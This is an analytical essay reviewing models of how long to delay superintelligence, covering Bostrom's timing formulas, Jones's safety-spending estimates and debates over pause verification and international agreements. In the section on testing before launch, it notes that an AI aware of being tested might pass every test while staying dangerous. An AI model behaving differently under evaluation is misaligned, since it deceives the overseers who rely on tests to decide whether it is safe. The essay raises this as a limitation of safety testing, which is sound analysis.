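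One opponent of the campaign group PauseAI wanted to discount the future at least slightly because distant predictions are so unreliable. This person would refuse a five-year delay that cut existential risk by 0.001 percentage points, but would seriously consider supporting one that cut it by 10 points. By Bostrom's estimate, a 0.001-point cut would justify waiting 10,000 years, so even the first delay would be well worth it. For people alive now, a five-year delay must cut risk by about 3.5 points to be worthwhile. The first delay would then be a terrible choice and the second a good one, which is much closer to how most people would react.

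A supporter of PauseAI calculated the expected value of waiting from 2034 until 2100, assuming that the delay would raise the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 70% and lose 1% of the value of success. Under those assumptions, waiting has a 39% higher expected value. It would be worthwhile even if 66 years of work raised the chance of success by only half a percentage point. The supporter believed that no reasonable choice of numbers would change the conclusion. But most people alive today would be dead by 2100, so someone who counts only the interests of people alive today could accept the 20-point improvement and still reject the delay.

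Katja Grace, in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), calls the stakes of over-regulating AI "minuscule" compared with those of under-regulating it, and thinks a halt is unlikely to last for an extremely long time. Her comparison is probably right on the impersonal view, unless waiting is itself dangerous. But the stakes of over-regulating do not seem minuscule on the person-affecting view, because a needless year of delay could mean tens of millions of deaths.

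### Barnett's objection

Barnett argues that the usual case for delay relies on Bostrom's conclusion but doesn't meet its conditions. An asteroid that destroyed all complex life would leave the future empty, but if AI replaced humanity, AI systems might build a civilisation across many galaxies, and a utilitarian who is impartial between species should count their welfare too. This would be a disaster for the people alive at the time, but it wouldn't obviously destroy most of the value of the future.

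According to Barnett, supporters of delay could answer that AI systems won't be conscious, or that their goals will be worse than ours from a utilitarian point of view, but they rarely argue for either claim in detail. He adds that many of them hold theories of consciousness under which AI probably could be conscious. Barnett suspects they are really motivated by an attachment to the human species, which impartial utilitarianism doesn't support.

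Some people who replied readily admitted the attachment. One said the survival of human civilisation mattered in itself. Another argued that each generation passes on most of its values through shared genes and culture, and that AI would inherit much less. Barnett answered that developers will train future AI on human data, and that nobody knows whether an AI civilisation would be better or worse than ours.

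The objection overturns Bostrom's result only with a very strong premise. Let v be the value of a future run by AI, as a fraction of the value of one run by people. Preventing a takeover then saves a share 1 − v of the future's value. If v is 0.9, cutting takeover risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of up to a million years, compared with 10 million if v is 0. The figure falls to ten years only if v is 0.999999. So someone who thinks an AI future would be even slightly worse on average should accept very long delays, provided that they don't discount the future and that waiting isn't dangerous.

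But Barnett thinks we can't tell whether v is above or below 1. If it is above 1, preventing a takeover makes the long-term future worse, and Bostrom's huge multiplier counts against delay. Few supporters of a pause would want their case to depend on a guess about the moral worth of alien minds, and they can make a less speculative case based on the interests of people alive now.

Barnett thinks those interests favour speed for anyone who puts the risk of extinction below about 15%. This conclusion doesn't follow from the level of risk alone. At a starting risk of 10%, a year of delay is worthwhile if it removes 6% of that risk, so the disagreement is about whether a year of work would remove that much.

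### Pricing research in the same way

The economist Charles Jones (2025) applies a similar test to spending in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* He assumes that companies will develop AI and asks how much of national income should go on making it safer. US government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of GDP per person (about $85,000). The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic to limit a disease that killed about 0.3% of people.

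Jones assumes that AI poses a single risk of extinction, ten years from now, and that spending reduces it with diminishing returns:

remaining risk = δ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)ᵍ]

Here δ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending could ever remove, g is total spending measured in years of GDP, and ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that spending one year's GDP would eliminate. In the main case, δ is 1%, and φ and ξ are both 0.5. Jones then finds the yearly budget at which another dollar spent on safety is worth the same as a dollar of consumption.

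| Assumption changed | Recommended share of GDP each year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| None (main case) | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| Twenty years until the danger arrives | 10.2% | 0.62% |
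| Future people count as much as one extra generation | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Except in the last row, these budgets give no weight to future generations. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen inputs, and the best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. In a third of the runs the best budget was zero, usually because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. Even 1% of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson's (2026) article for Stanford's business school.

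The recommended spending looks too high given the value Jones places on a life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000. Jones appears to have counted ten years of benefits from the spending but only one year of its cost. With all ten years of cost included, the first dollar in the main case buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety, and the best budget is zero. The same equation gives 15.8% if the starting risk is 10% instead of 1%. So the conclusion that society should spend heavily still holds for most people in this debate, but Jones's claim that a 1% risk justifies it does not.

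Jones's value of life also lets us compare research with delay. If 0.7% of people die because of a year's delay, the delay costs the equivalent of $70,000 per person, about as much as spending 8% of GDP on research for ten years. Counting only people alive now, either would have to lower existential risk by 0.7 percentage points to be worth its cost. A research budget of 1% of GDP for one year would have to lower it by only 0.0085 points. If the starting risk is 20% and spending works as well as Jones assumes, the first such budget lowers it by about 0.07 points, eight times the required reduction. The comparison applies American incomes to deaths worldwide, and nobody has measured how well safety spending works on this scale.

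Delay and research also compete for the same computing power. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a company that divides its computing power between customers, safety research and work on more capable AI. The company can do more safety research by serving its customers less, which causes no delay, or by cutting capability work, which does. Gan measures both options by the services that customers lose.

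In Gan's main case, taking the computing power from customers, mostly early on, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% for someone whose initial estimate is lower. Each result is within one percentage point of the best Gan found with rules that also cut capability work. The model covers only takeoff and allows a limited loss of services, so it doesn't test anything like a ten-year pause. But within those limits, a company could get nearly all the available reduction in risk without postponing any cures.

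## Models of the best length of delay

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) works out how long to delay superintelligence before another year of waiting would do more harm than good, counting only the interests of people who already exist. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Waiting may give the surgeon time to improve, but the patient could die first. In most of his examples, the best delay is shorter than ten years, and if the initial risk is low, it is usually best not to delay at all.

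### Launching now or never

Bostrom's simplest model has two options, launching superintelligence today and never launching it. He assumes that without superintelligence, people alive today would live another 40 years on average, which is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth (73) minus its median age (a little over 30). He also assumes that after a successful launch, medicine would reduce everyone's yearly chance of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. People would then live another 1,400 years on average.

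If a launch has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 97%. At a 90% risk of death, the average is still 140 years, more than three times what people have now.

The highest worthwhile risk depends heavily on how much longer people would live. It would be 33% if superintelligence gave them 60 more years instead of 1,400, and 67% if each of those 60 years were also twice as good as a year of life today.

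Bostrom told critics that the 97% figure shows only how high the risk of dying can be before launching superintelligence lowers life expectancy. He doesn't say people should accept that risk, and few would. The comparison is also with never building superintelligence, which is not what most supporters of a pause want. Bostrom thinks even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who call for a global ban with no end date, seem to favour building it eventually.

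### When to stop waiting

Bostrom's next model lets people choose when to launch. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of death before launch, m₁ the yearly chance of death after a successful launch, and p the risk that launching today would kill everyone. Safety work lowers the launch risk from p at a continuous rate k. If the risk falls by 5% a year, k = −ln(0.95), or about 0.051.

Someone with a constant yearly chance of death m₁ lives for 1/m₁ years on average, so launching today gives each person (1 − p)/m₁ expected years. Waiting for a very short time dt changes this in three ways:

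- People live through the wait, which adds dt years.
- A fraction m₀dt of them die and lose their chance of a long life, which subtracts m₀dt × (1 − p)/m₁ years.
- The risk falls by kp dt, which adds kp dt/m₁ years.

The best time to launch is when the gains and the loss are equal:

1 + kp/m₁ = m₀(1 − p)/m₁

Solving for p gives the stopping rule:

launch when p = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + k)

If the risk starts at p₀, above this level, the time it takes to fall that far is:

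t = (1/k) × ln[p₀(m₀ + k) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

Bostrom derives the same formula in his first appendix by maximising total expected years of life. Without any safety progress, k is zero and the rule becomes 1 − m₁/m₀, which is again the 97% threshold.

The next table applies the rule to a starting risk of 50%, with Bostrom's values of m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400.

| Fall in risk each year | Risk at which to launch | Best delay |
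|---|---|---|
| 2% | 54% or less | None |
| 5% | 32% | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 20% | 10% | 7.3 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

Very slow and very fast progress both favour an early launch. If the risk falls by 2% a year, the first year of waiting lowers it by only one percentage point, from 50% to 49%. During that year 2.5% of people die in the model, and half of them would have survived a launch, so waiting loses more lives than it saves. If the risk falls by 50% a year, the first year of waiting saves far more lives than it loses, but after four years the risk is only about 3%, so waiting longer can reduce it very little.

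The best delay is longest at an intermediate rate of progress. With a 50% starting risk, it peaks at 9.6 years, when the risk falls by about 7.5% a year, so no steady rate of progress would justify a full ten years in this model unless the starting risk were higher. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the best delay is 13.8 years for a starting risk of 80%, eight months for 20%, and zero for 5%.

A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* worried that the launch would never come, because anyone who repeated the calculation a year later would get the same waiting time. The waiting time would stay the same only if safety work had stalled, because the rule is to launch once risk falls to a set level, and a year of progress brings the risk closer to that level. People might still put off a launch for other reasons. Bostrom notes that if the people in charge are always fairly young and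 healthy, they may always prefer to wait a few more decades.

Another commenter thought that Bostrom could have made an immediate launch look best in almost every case by assuming lives of a million years instead of 1,400. This is a fair criticism of the now-or-never test, where the threshold would rise to nearly 100%. But in the timing model, assuming million-year lives shortens the best delay only from 8.8 years to 8.2. The change is small because people who wait lose the long life only if they die before it becomes available, and that risk is the same however long the life would be.

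### How sensitive the delay is

The best delay is often only slightly better than delays of very different lengths. With a 50% starting risk and 5% progress, people can expect 700 more years if they launch immediately, 774 if they wait the best 8.8 years, and 713 if they wait 20. Waiting more than twice as long as the best delay is therefore still slightly better than not waiting. Anyone with even a modest reason to care about something other than their own life expectancy could reasonably choose a much longer delay.

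The assumed death rate matters more. A constant m₀ of 1/40 gives the right average lifespan but makes 2.5% of people die every year, starting now. The real figure is about 0.8%, because most people alive today are young and will not die for several decades. At 0.8%, the rule gives a delay of 27 years instead of 8.8. This is too long, because people would age during the delay and more of them would die each year. If the death rate had risen to, say, 1.2% after 20 years, the rule would give a delay of almost exactly 20. A more realistic death rate therefore roughly doubles the best delay in this example, even for someone who gives no weight to future generations.

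People's estimates of the starting risk make just as much difference. Ryan Greenblatt's 2025 figures imply a 20% risk of takeover if the leading company spends its lead on safety, and a further fall of about 10% a year if governments allow more time. With Bostrom's death rate, the rule gives a delay of eight months. Eli Lifland's figures of 60% and about 14% give a delay of almost ten years.

Both figures are for takeover, but Bostrom's p is the chance that everyone dies or, more generally, the share of people expected to die. If half of people would survive a takeover, as Greenblatt expects, the best delay is zero using Greenblatt's figures and about five years using Lifland's. The more realistic death rate would lengthen the best delay under Lifland's figures.

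### Discounting, quality of life and caution

Bostrom then adds three complications, one at a time. The table follows four cases through all of them.

| Model | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year | 80% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | None | 14.3 years |
| With 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years | 75.8 years |
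| And life twice as good after launch | None | 6.7 years | None | 27.1 years |
| And diminishing value of extra life | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years | 31.7 years |

Discounting means caring less about a year of life the further away it is. At 3% a year, 1,400 expected years are worth about as much as 33 undiscounted ones, and 40 expected years are worth about 18. A successful launch then makes life less than twice as valuable, instead of 35 times as valuable. The discount rate is added to m₀ + k in the denominator of the stopping rule, and without safety progress the highest worthwhile risk falls from 97% to 44%. Patient people, who discount less, therefore have more reason to launch early, because they place more value on the distant years of the very long life that a successful launch would bring.

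Impatience can shorten the best delay if life after launch is much better as well as longer, because impatient people want the better life sooner. With a 50% risk falling by 10% a year, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the best delay from 10.4 to 12.5 years when quality of life stays the same. When life after launch is twice as good, the same change shortens the best delay from 7.7 to 5.7 years.

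With a 3% annual discount rate and 10% annual progress on safety, nobody should launch while the risk is above 34%, even if success would bring an infinitely good future. A better future gives people more reason to care about reaching it, and when the risk is high, waiting improves their chances.

The last complication is that most people are cautious about risking their lives. Few would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. Bostrom allows for this by assuming that each extra year is worth less than the one before, at a rate taken from studies in health economics. This makes the best delay longer in most cases, but people in the model still take large risks. In the second case in the table, they launch when there is a 21% chance that everyone will die.

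With 1% safety progress and a starting risk of 50%, the best delay goes from nothing to 29 years, back to nothing, and then to four years, depending on how people value their own futures. If progress is that slow, people who agree on all the facts about AI could still disagree by decades about how long to wait. With 10% progress and the same starting risk, the best delay stays between about 7 and 11 years.

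### Progress that comes in stages

Safety work probably won't reduce risk at a steady rate. In Bostrom's multi-phase model, researchers make moderate progress until superintelligence becomes technically possible to deploy. They can then study the actual system, run tests on it and use it to help with the research, so the risk falls at the following rates during a pause:

- 70% a year for the first 3.6 months
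- 25% a year for the next year
- 5% or 10% a year for the following five years
- 2% a year after that

If superintelligence is ready to deploy today, the best pauses are:

| Starting risk | If progress in the five-year phase is 5% a year | If it is 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 4.1 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |

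Nearly every pause in the table ends when one of the phases ends. The first three phases end after 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years. Bostrom's finding that a pause of about a year is often best therefore largely follows from his assumption that fast progress lasts about that long. If it lasted three years, the best pause for medium risks would probably be close to three years. It is plausible that progress is fastest just after the real system becomes available, but nobody has evidence about how many months the fast period would last.

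The remaining risk is also high. The first 1.3 years cut the risk by 48%, so someone who starts with a 50% risk and launches at that point still faces a 26% chance of disaster.

Bostrom also models what happens if people can speed up the period before superintelligence is ready. Suppose that period would normally last five years, the risk starts at 20%, and early safety work lowers it by 10% a year. The best policy is then to skip the five years, pause for 1.3 years once superintelligence is ready, and launch it 3.7 years earlier than normal. If the risk starts at 80%, the best policy is to use all five years and then pause for another three. Bostrom sums up the general advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

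The case for speeding up is weaker than the case for pausing at the end. In the model, the only harm from rushing is the loss of the safety research developers would have done in the meantime. In practice, rushing could also make the final pause harder to arrange. If that pause didn't happen, people would have lost the early research without getting the faster progress later.

Bostrom's models also assume that all the danger comes at launch. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) includes the possibility that AI causes a catastrophe during development, and examines when to insert a pause of fixed length. A late pause gives researchers stronger AI models to study, and what they learn has less time to go out of date. But until the pause comes, people face the dangers of development without that knowledge. A late pause is better only if its advantages outweigh this danger, so Bostrom's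 advice to hurry through the early stages doesn't hold in general.

None of these models measures how fast safety work reduces risk. Gan, whose model of computing power is among the most detailed, assumes that a 12-month pause would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, and works out from this how productive safety research must be. When Gan varies this assumption, the remaining risk under one of the best policies ranges from 43% to 58%. Researchers can use a more elaborate model to work out what follows from an estimate of safety progress, but not to check whether the estimate is right.

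### Testing before launch

A fixed pause is a poor choice if people will learn more while they wait. In another of Bostrom's models, nobody knows how dangerous the system is. Its starting risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Researchers test the system each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the chance that it fails a test equals its current risk.

If superintelligence is ready now and progress in the five-year phase is 5% a year, people wait an average of 1.4 years for a system whose true initial risk was 1%, and 8.9 years for one whose true initial risk was 99%. Compared with the best fixed pause, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 23% to 21%. If progress is 10% a year, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years but raises the average risk at launch from 15% to 17%.

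Across Bostrom's eight scenarios, testing raises expected welfare by at most 3.6%. He attributes this partly to his assumption that tests are infrequent and not very sensitive. They can distinguish a terrible system from one that isn't obviously terrible, but not reliably a 10% risk from a 20% risk. The tests also depend on the system being honest. An AI that knew when researchers were testing it might pass every test while remaining very dangerous, and people would launch it early because of misleading results.

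### Existential risk as the cost of waiting

On the impersonal view, the main downside of waiting is the background hazard, the chance that something other than superintelligence destroys humanity's future first. A 2021 model by Binder, which Bostrom cites, weighs this hazard against the risk of launching superintelligence. In this model, people should wait as long as each year of safety work raises the chance of a successful launch by a larger proportion than that year's background hazard.

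With a constant background hazard h, and no hazard after a successful launch, this becomes:

launch when p = h ÷ (h + k)

It is the same stopping rule, with h in place of m₀ and m₁ set to zero. The next table illustrates it with an assumed background hazard of 0.1% a year and, again, a starting risk of 50%. The last column isn't an estimate by Bostrom or Binder.

| Fall in risk each year | Best delay if deaths are the cost | Best delay if existential hazard is the cost |
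|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | 117 years |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 64 years |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 21 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 8.4 years |

At 5% progress, people who hold the person-affecting view would launch at a 32% risk, but those who hold the impersonal view would wait until the risk was below 2%. The assumptions about AI are the same in both columns, so two people could agree on every technical question and still recommend delays more than 50 years apart.

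The background hazard also has a large effect on the best delay. If the hazard is 1% a year instead of 0.1%, the best delay at 5% progress falls from 64 years to 22. If it is 0.01%, the best delay rises to 108 years. People who expect engineered pandemics or nuclear war to become much more likely should therefore want superintelligence sooner, provided it would protect them from these dangers.

Waiting forever can't be best in this model, because a constant hazard eventually destroys any civilisation that never launches. But launching immediately is best only if progress is extremely slow. With a 50% starting risk and a 0.1% hazard, the risk would have to fall by about 0.1% a year or less.

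The model implies that safety research could prompt a government to launch earlier than is best for everyone. A government that fears being destroyed by its enemies faces a higher hazard than humanity as a whole, so it should be willing to launch earlier. If it puts its own hazard at 1% a year, it will launch when the risk falls to 16%, long before the 2% that would be best for everyone. Suppose researchers publish a technique that cuts the risk from 20% to 15%. The government may now launch when it would otherwise have waited, exposing everyone else to a 15% risk that year. The technique could still help in the long run, but safety techniques are much more useful if somebody can also stop the most impatient government from launching.

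### Running a dangerous AI for a limited time

Before his work on safety budgets, Jones asked a related question in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his model, AI speeds up economic growth but carries the same small chance of causing extinction each year people use it, and they must choose when to switch it off.

In a simple version, consumption per person grows at rate g, the yearly risk of extinction is δ, and people use the AI for T years. The chance that they survive is e^(−δT), so they choose T to maximise:

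e^(−δT) × u(c)

Here c is consumption at the end of the period and u(c) is how good a year of life is at that level. The best moment to stop is when:

u(c) ÷ [c × u′(c)] = g ÷ δ

The left-hand side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It rises as people get richer, because extra consumption becomes less important to them while staying alive does not.

For example, suppose that AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction each year, and that a year of life is initially worth six times a year's consumption. People should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. If the value of consumption grows with its logarithm, they stop after 40 years, when they are 55 times as rich, and accept a 33% chance of extinction. If the value of extra consumption falls faster (relative risk aversion of 2 instead of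 1), they stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer, and accept a risk of about 4%.

So in this model the acceptable risk of extinction varies eightfold across reasonable assumptions about how much very rich people gain from becoming even richer. Bostrom's summary of Jones's work also notes that people should tolerate much more risk if AI lowers ordinary death rates. People soon become rich enough that more wealth no longer justifies a risk of death, but a longer life still can. This is why Bostrom's own models, in which the main benefit is a longer life, allow such large risks.

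In Jones's model, people have no reason to wait before using AI, because the yearly risk never changes. An extension by Houlden, also from 2024, adds economic growth without AI, as well as safety progress from pausing or investment. Growth without AI weakens the case for taking the risk, because people get richer anyway. Safety progress can make it worthwhile to pause first and use the AI later.

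A pause that makes AI safer may not lower the total risk that people choose to take. In the more cautious example above, suppose a pause halves the yearly risk to 0.5%. The best period of use lengthens from 4.5 to 11 years, and the total chance of extinction rises from 4.4% to 5.3%, because the longer use adds more risk than the pause removes. People are still better off, because they end up three times as rich instead of 57% richer. Reducing existential risk would also require keeping the original stopping date.

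### Future people, preferences and consent

The most common objection to Bostrom's paper is that it leaves out future generations. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom finds this omission especially surprising because Bostrom's earlier work did so much to persuade people that future lives matter. Haggstrom also thinks the paper ignores what people alive today want. He believes that most of them, if asked what risk of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for a chance of living to 1,000, would reject the whole idea. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone launches superintelligence, and complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

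Bostrom answered similar criticism in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He does not consider the person-affecting view correct on its own, but he thinks it could be part of a more plausible view and that it is therefore useful to know what it implies. He also argued that governments come closer to serving existing citizens than to considering everyone who might live in the distant future, since they spend much less on that future than on the present.

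A critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from not caring about them at all. If everyone became infertile but lived happily until they died, almost any politician would call it a catastrophe, but Bostrom's models would count it as no loss. The critic also pointed out that Bostrom often omits the condition that his claims hold only on a person-affecting view, for instance when he writes that surgery is the appropriate comparison.

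The critic is right about the infertility case, and people wouldn't need to care very much about the future to change Bostrom's results. One commenter recalculated the delays for people who would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk of extinction starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay for purely selfish people is eight months, which gives them a life expectancy of 1,120 years. People willing to accept 1,008 years would wait 11 years, which would lower the risk to 6%, compared with about 19% after eight months. In every case in Bostrom's basic table, giving up this 10% lengthened the delay by at least four years, and often by 10 to 20.

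The calculation assumes that safety progress continues at the same rate for the whole delay. It also uses up the full 10%, whether or not the last few years reduce the risk by much. But it shows that Bostrom's short delays depend on people caring almost nothing about what happens after they die. A person who cares even a little should consider how much safety each further year provides, since further years lose little where the curve is flat around the best delay.

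Another commenter asked readers to imagine a superintelligence that would certainly kill 97% of people and let the rest live 1,400 years. Average lifespan would be the same as with a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives 1,400 years, and humanity would survive, yet most people would find it monstrous. Bostrom replied that deliberately killing part of the population may be worse than allowing a risky technology to develop, even if life expectancy is the same. He added that the result would be very unequal, which many people also care about. These are good reasons to treat the cases differently, but they depend on moral considerations that his models leave out, so they also support the critics' view that life expectancy is too narrow a test.

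The models also leave out fates worse than death, because they count a failed launch as zero further years of life. One commenter thought the more likely failure was an AI that obeyed a few powerful people and let them keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If that is a serious possibility, the models' optimal launch dates are too early.

Existing people also have conflicting interests. The old and the sick have the least time to wait, so they should generally prefer an earlier launch. So should people who are poor or miserable, because they have less to lose if it fails. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off therefore shortens the best delay. He thinks any concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because the old want their grandchildren to be safe and the young want their grandparents to be cured.

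### Life extension without superintelligence

Bostrom's main results assume that without superintelligence people will keep dying at today's rates. If ordinary medicine could slow ageing, it could be reasonable to wait much longer. In his example, a treatment slows age-related decline by 90% within five years. It might then be best to launch superintelligence in 50 years, because no more people would die during the wait than now die in less than ten years. The treatment wouldn't have to exist yet, as long as people could confidently expect it.

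He also recalculates the multi-phase model with a death rate that falls to 1/1,400 as soon as superintelligence becomes possible. With an 80% starting risk and 5% progress in the five-year phase, the best pause lengthens from 6.3 to 18 years. If people also discount the future at 1.5% instead of 3%, the best pause lengthens to almost 34 years.

A commenter objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. He works through eight scenarios for safety progress but treats the main alternative way of saving lives as a side calculation. In the now-or-never test, a 20% chance that ordinary medicine gives people alive today 1,400 years would raise their life expectancy without superintelligence from 40 years to 312, which would lower the highest worthwhile risk from 97% to 78%. A 50% chance would lower it to 49%.

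Other commenters suggested cryonics, which preserves people's bodies or brains at very low temperatures in the hope that later technology can revive them. If it worked, people who died during a delay might still have a chance of a long life. Bostrom thinks there is a reasonable chance that current methods preserve enough for revival, but almost nobody signs up, and he sees formidable social obstacles. He expects more people to accept anti-ageing medicine than cryonics, though progress has been slow, and expensive treatments might not reach most of the world. He gives no probability for either.

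Bostrom hopes that AI short of superintelligence could speed up anti-ageing research, and takes this as another reason to pause late. He doubts that death rates would fall quickly, though, because clinical trials take time. If they fell slowly, a pause of a year or two would end before most people benefited, but a pause of several decades might do much less harm in its later years.

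## The chance that each policy succeeds

A policy's expected value is its benefit multiplied by its chance of happening, but a campaign or research grant should be credited only for how much it raises that chance. Carlsmith makes this point about restraint. An unlikely pause can still be worth working on if effort raises its odds, while more work on a likely one may be unnecessary. Low odds are still some evidence against working on a policy, since they often reflect obstacles that one more campaign won't overcome.

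### Estimates of the odds

A commenter on Soares (2025), *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, apparently Ryan Greenblatt, thought there was about a 7% chance that society's response to misaligned AI would come near the rational level. "Rational" here is by the standards of someone who would slow AI down only if each year of delay cut the risk of extinction by more than one percentage point. The commenter thought even this person should probably want about ten years of delay before wildly superhuman AI, along with massive spending on safety.

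The 7% covers spending as well as delay, and a pause of a few months would fall far short, so it is not the chance of a pause. The commenter argued that the moral dispute over how much delay is worthwhile makes little practical difference, because the world will probably do much less than either side recommends.

Other estimates cover different events. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports the odds that individual *AI 2040* authors give their own plan. A 2023 forum essay against long pauses gave the highest range, because its writer feared that a temporary ban would become permanent.

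| Who made the estimate | Event | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Apparently Greenblatt | Spending and delay near the rational level | About 7% |
| AI Futures Project | Plan A or something like it | 5–20% |
| Individual authors of *AI 2040*, as reported by Friedman | Plan A | 3–15% |
| Writer of the 2023 essay | Legal limits that hold back advanced AI for over ten years, with no fixed end date | 10–50% |

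Eli Lifland estimates that replacing Plan C, in which the leading company uses its own lead to work on safety, with Plan A would reduce takeover risk by 32 percentage points. A 7% chance of making that change would therefore reduce expected risk by about 2 points, and a 20% chance would reduce it by about 6.

### Getting rivals to agree

Carlsmith thinks the race to superintelligence may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to. People often describe it instead as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. In Carlsmith's example, the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Rushing is therefore safer if the rival is rushing, but it adds 40 percentage points of risk if the rival is holding back.

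Suppose a country that rushes always wins, and let c be the chance that the rival holds back if you do. Holding back then carries a risk of 10c + 60(1 − c) per cent, which is below 50% whenever c is above 20%. On these numbers, leaders who care only about avoiding extinction need some trust to cooperate, but not much. If a government announces that its rival will certainly cheat, it may cause a race between them.

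Friedman thinks a shared fear of disaster would not settle the hardest parts of a deal between the United States and China. Plan A would give China access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which makes it attractive to Beijing but probably unacceptable to Washington. A deal that preserved the American lead would have the opposite problem. Friedman also thinks the plan requires each government to have the other's strengths. The American president would have to direct private companies through Congress, the courts and a divided set of agencies, while China would have to accept outside audits of work with military uses.

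Another critic pointed out that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes. In the scenario, when a Chinese company makes a breakthrough that American regulators consider dangerous, the two presidents threaten each other by phone until they reach a compromise. The critic also doubted that China would feel any need for a deal, since it was perhaps eight months behind the US in AI models but led in batteries, industrial robots, electricity and much else.

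The AI Futures Project replied that even a loosely structured deal would improve on the status quo, and that whichever country is behind has more reason to want one. If China catches up, the US should therefore want a deal more, but whichever country pulls ahead should want one less, and both have to agree. The best time to negotiate may be when neither government is sure which country is ahead.

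Domestic politics could help. A consultant whom the AI Futures Project paid to criticise the scenario expects AI to disrupt American and Chinese politics badly enough to make both governments cautious, and thinks a treaty would be sturdier if it grew out of domestic regulation. Kokotajlo now recommends a similar order in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, with the US regulating its own companies first and then inviting China to match it. He expects the American rules to slow Chinese developers too, because they largely build on American progress.

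### Catching secret projects

Governments also need a way to check that nobody is cheating. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* asks whether Washington would accept a freeze without being able to confirm that Beijing was observing it. Kokotajlo proposes monitoring the chips. About 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in data centres large enough to declare and inspect, and he expects monitoring equipment to add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new one. Friedman replies that much of this equipment doesn't exist yet. By the project's own assessment, core parts of the work are behind schedule or haven't begun, but the scenario allows only about three years to go from prototypes to worldwide enforcement.

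Algorithms are much harder to monitor. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. If that continued during a pause, a secret project with 10% of the leader's computing power would match the paused leader in a little over two years, and one with 1% would take about four and a half. The estimated halving time ranges from 5 to 14 months, so the project with 1% could take anywhere from under three years to almost eight.

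*AI 2040* assumes a covert project with the equivalent of 500,000 H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, when the world has 200 million. By the same arithmetic, the project would need almost six years of algorithmic progress to make up the 400-fold difference. It might take longer, since researchers with few chips can't run many experiments, or less time if useful methods leaked through published research or somebody found a radically better design. In a discussion of thezvi's post on the plan, a defender replied that such discoveries have rarely been made with far less computing power than the leaders had.

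Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could probably be confident in a pause for at least a few years, but that undetected algorithmic progress might cause a decades-long pause to fail. He also thinks it would be hard to end a pause safely, because international inspectors would have to study the design of the next generation of AI before anyone built it, and each government would expect the inspectors to pass its secrets to its rival.

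Stricter enforcement would catch more cheating, but it could increase other dangers. The critic who objected to the lack of a dispute procedure also warned that the monitoring equipment would let governments read almost anything people did with AI. In the earlier example with a 20% risk from misalignment and a 30% risk from everything else, a pause that halves the misalignment risk lowers the total risk from 44% to 37%. If surveillance raises the other risk to 35%, the total is 41.5%, so the pause loses almost two thirds of its benefit.

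The developers who leave a pause are also unlikely to be the careful ones. *Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, a forum essay, warns that a pause rewards whoever is most willing to cut corners. One commenter elsewhere expected that if private companies paused, secret military research would become the frontier within about three years. In either case, a pause might delay superintelligence but leave worse actors in control of it.

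### Pauses that collapse and pauses that never end

According to Friedman, *AI 2040* puts the chance that its agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years at about 48%. That is a little over 6% a year, twice the rate in the earlier example, where the third decade of a pause made success slightly less likely.

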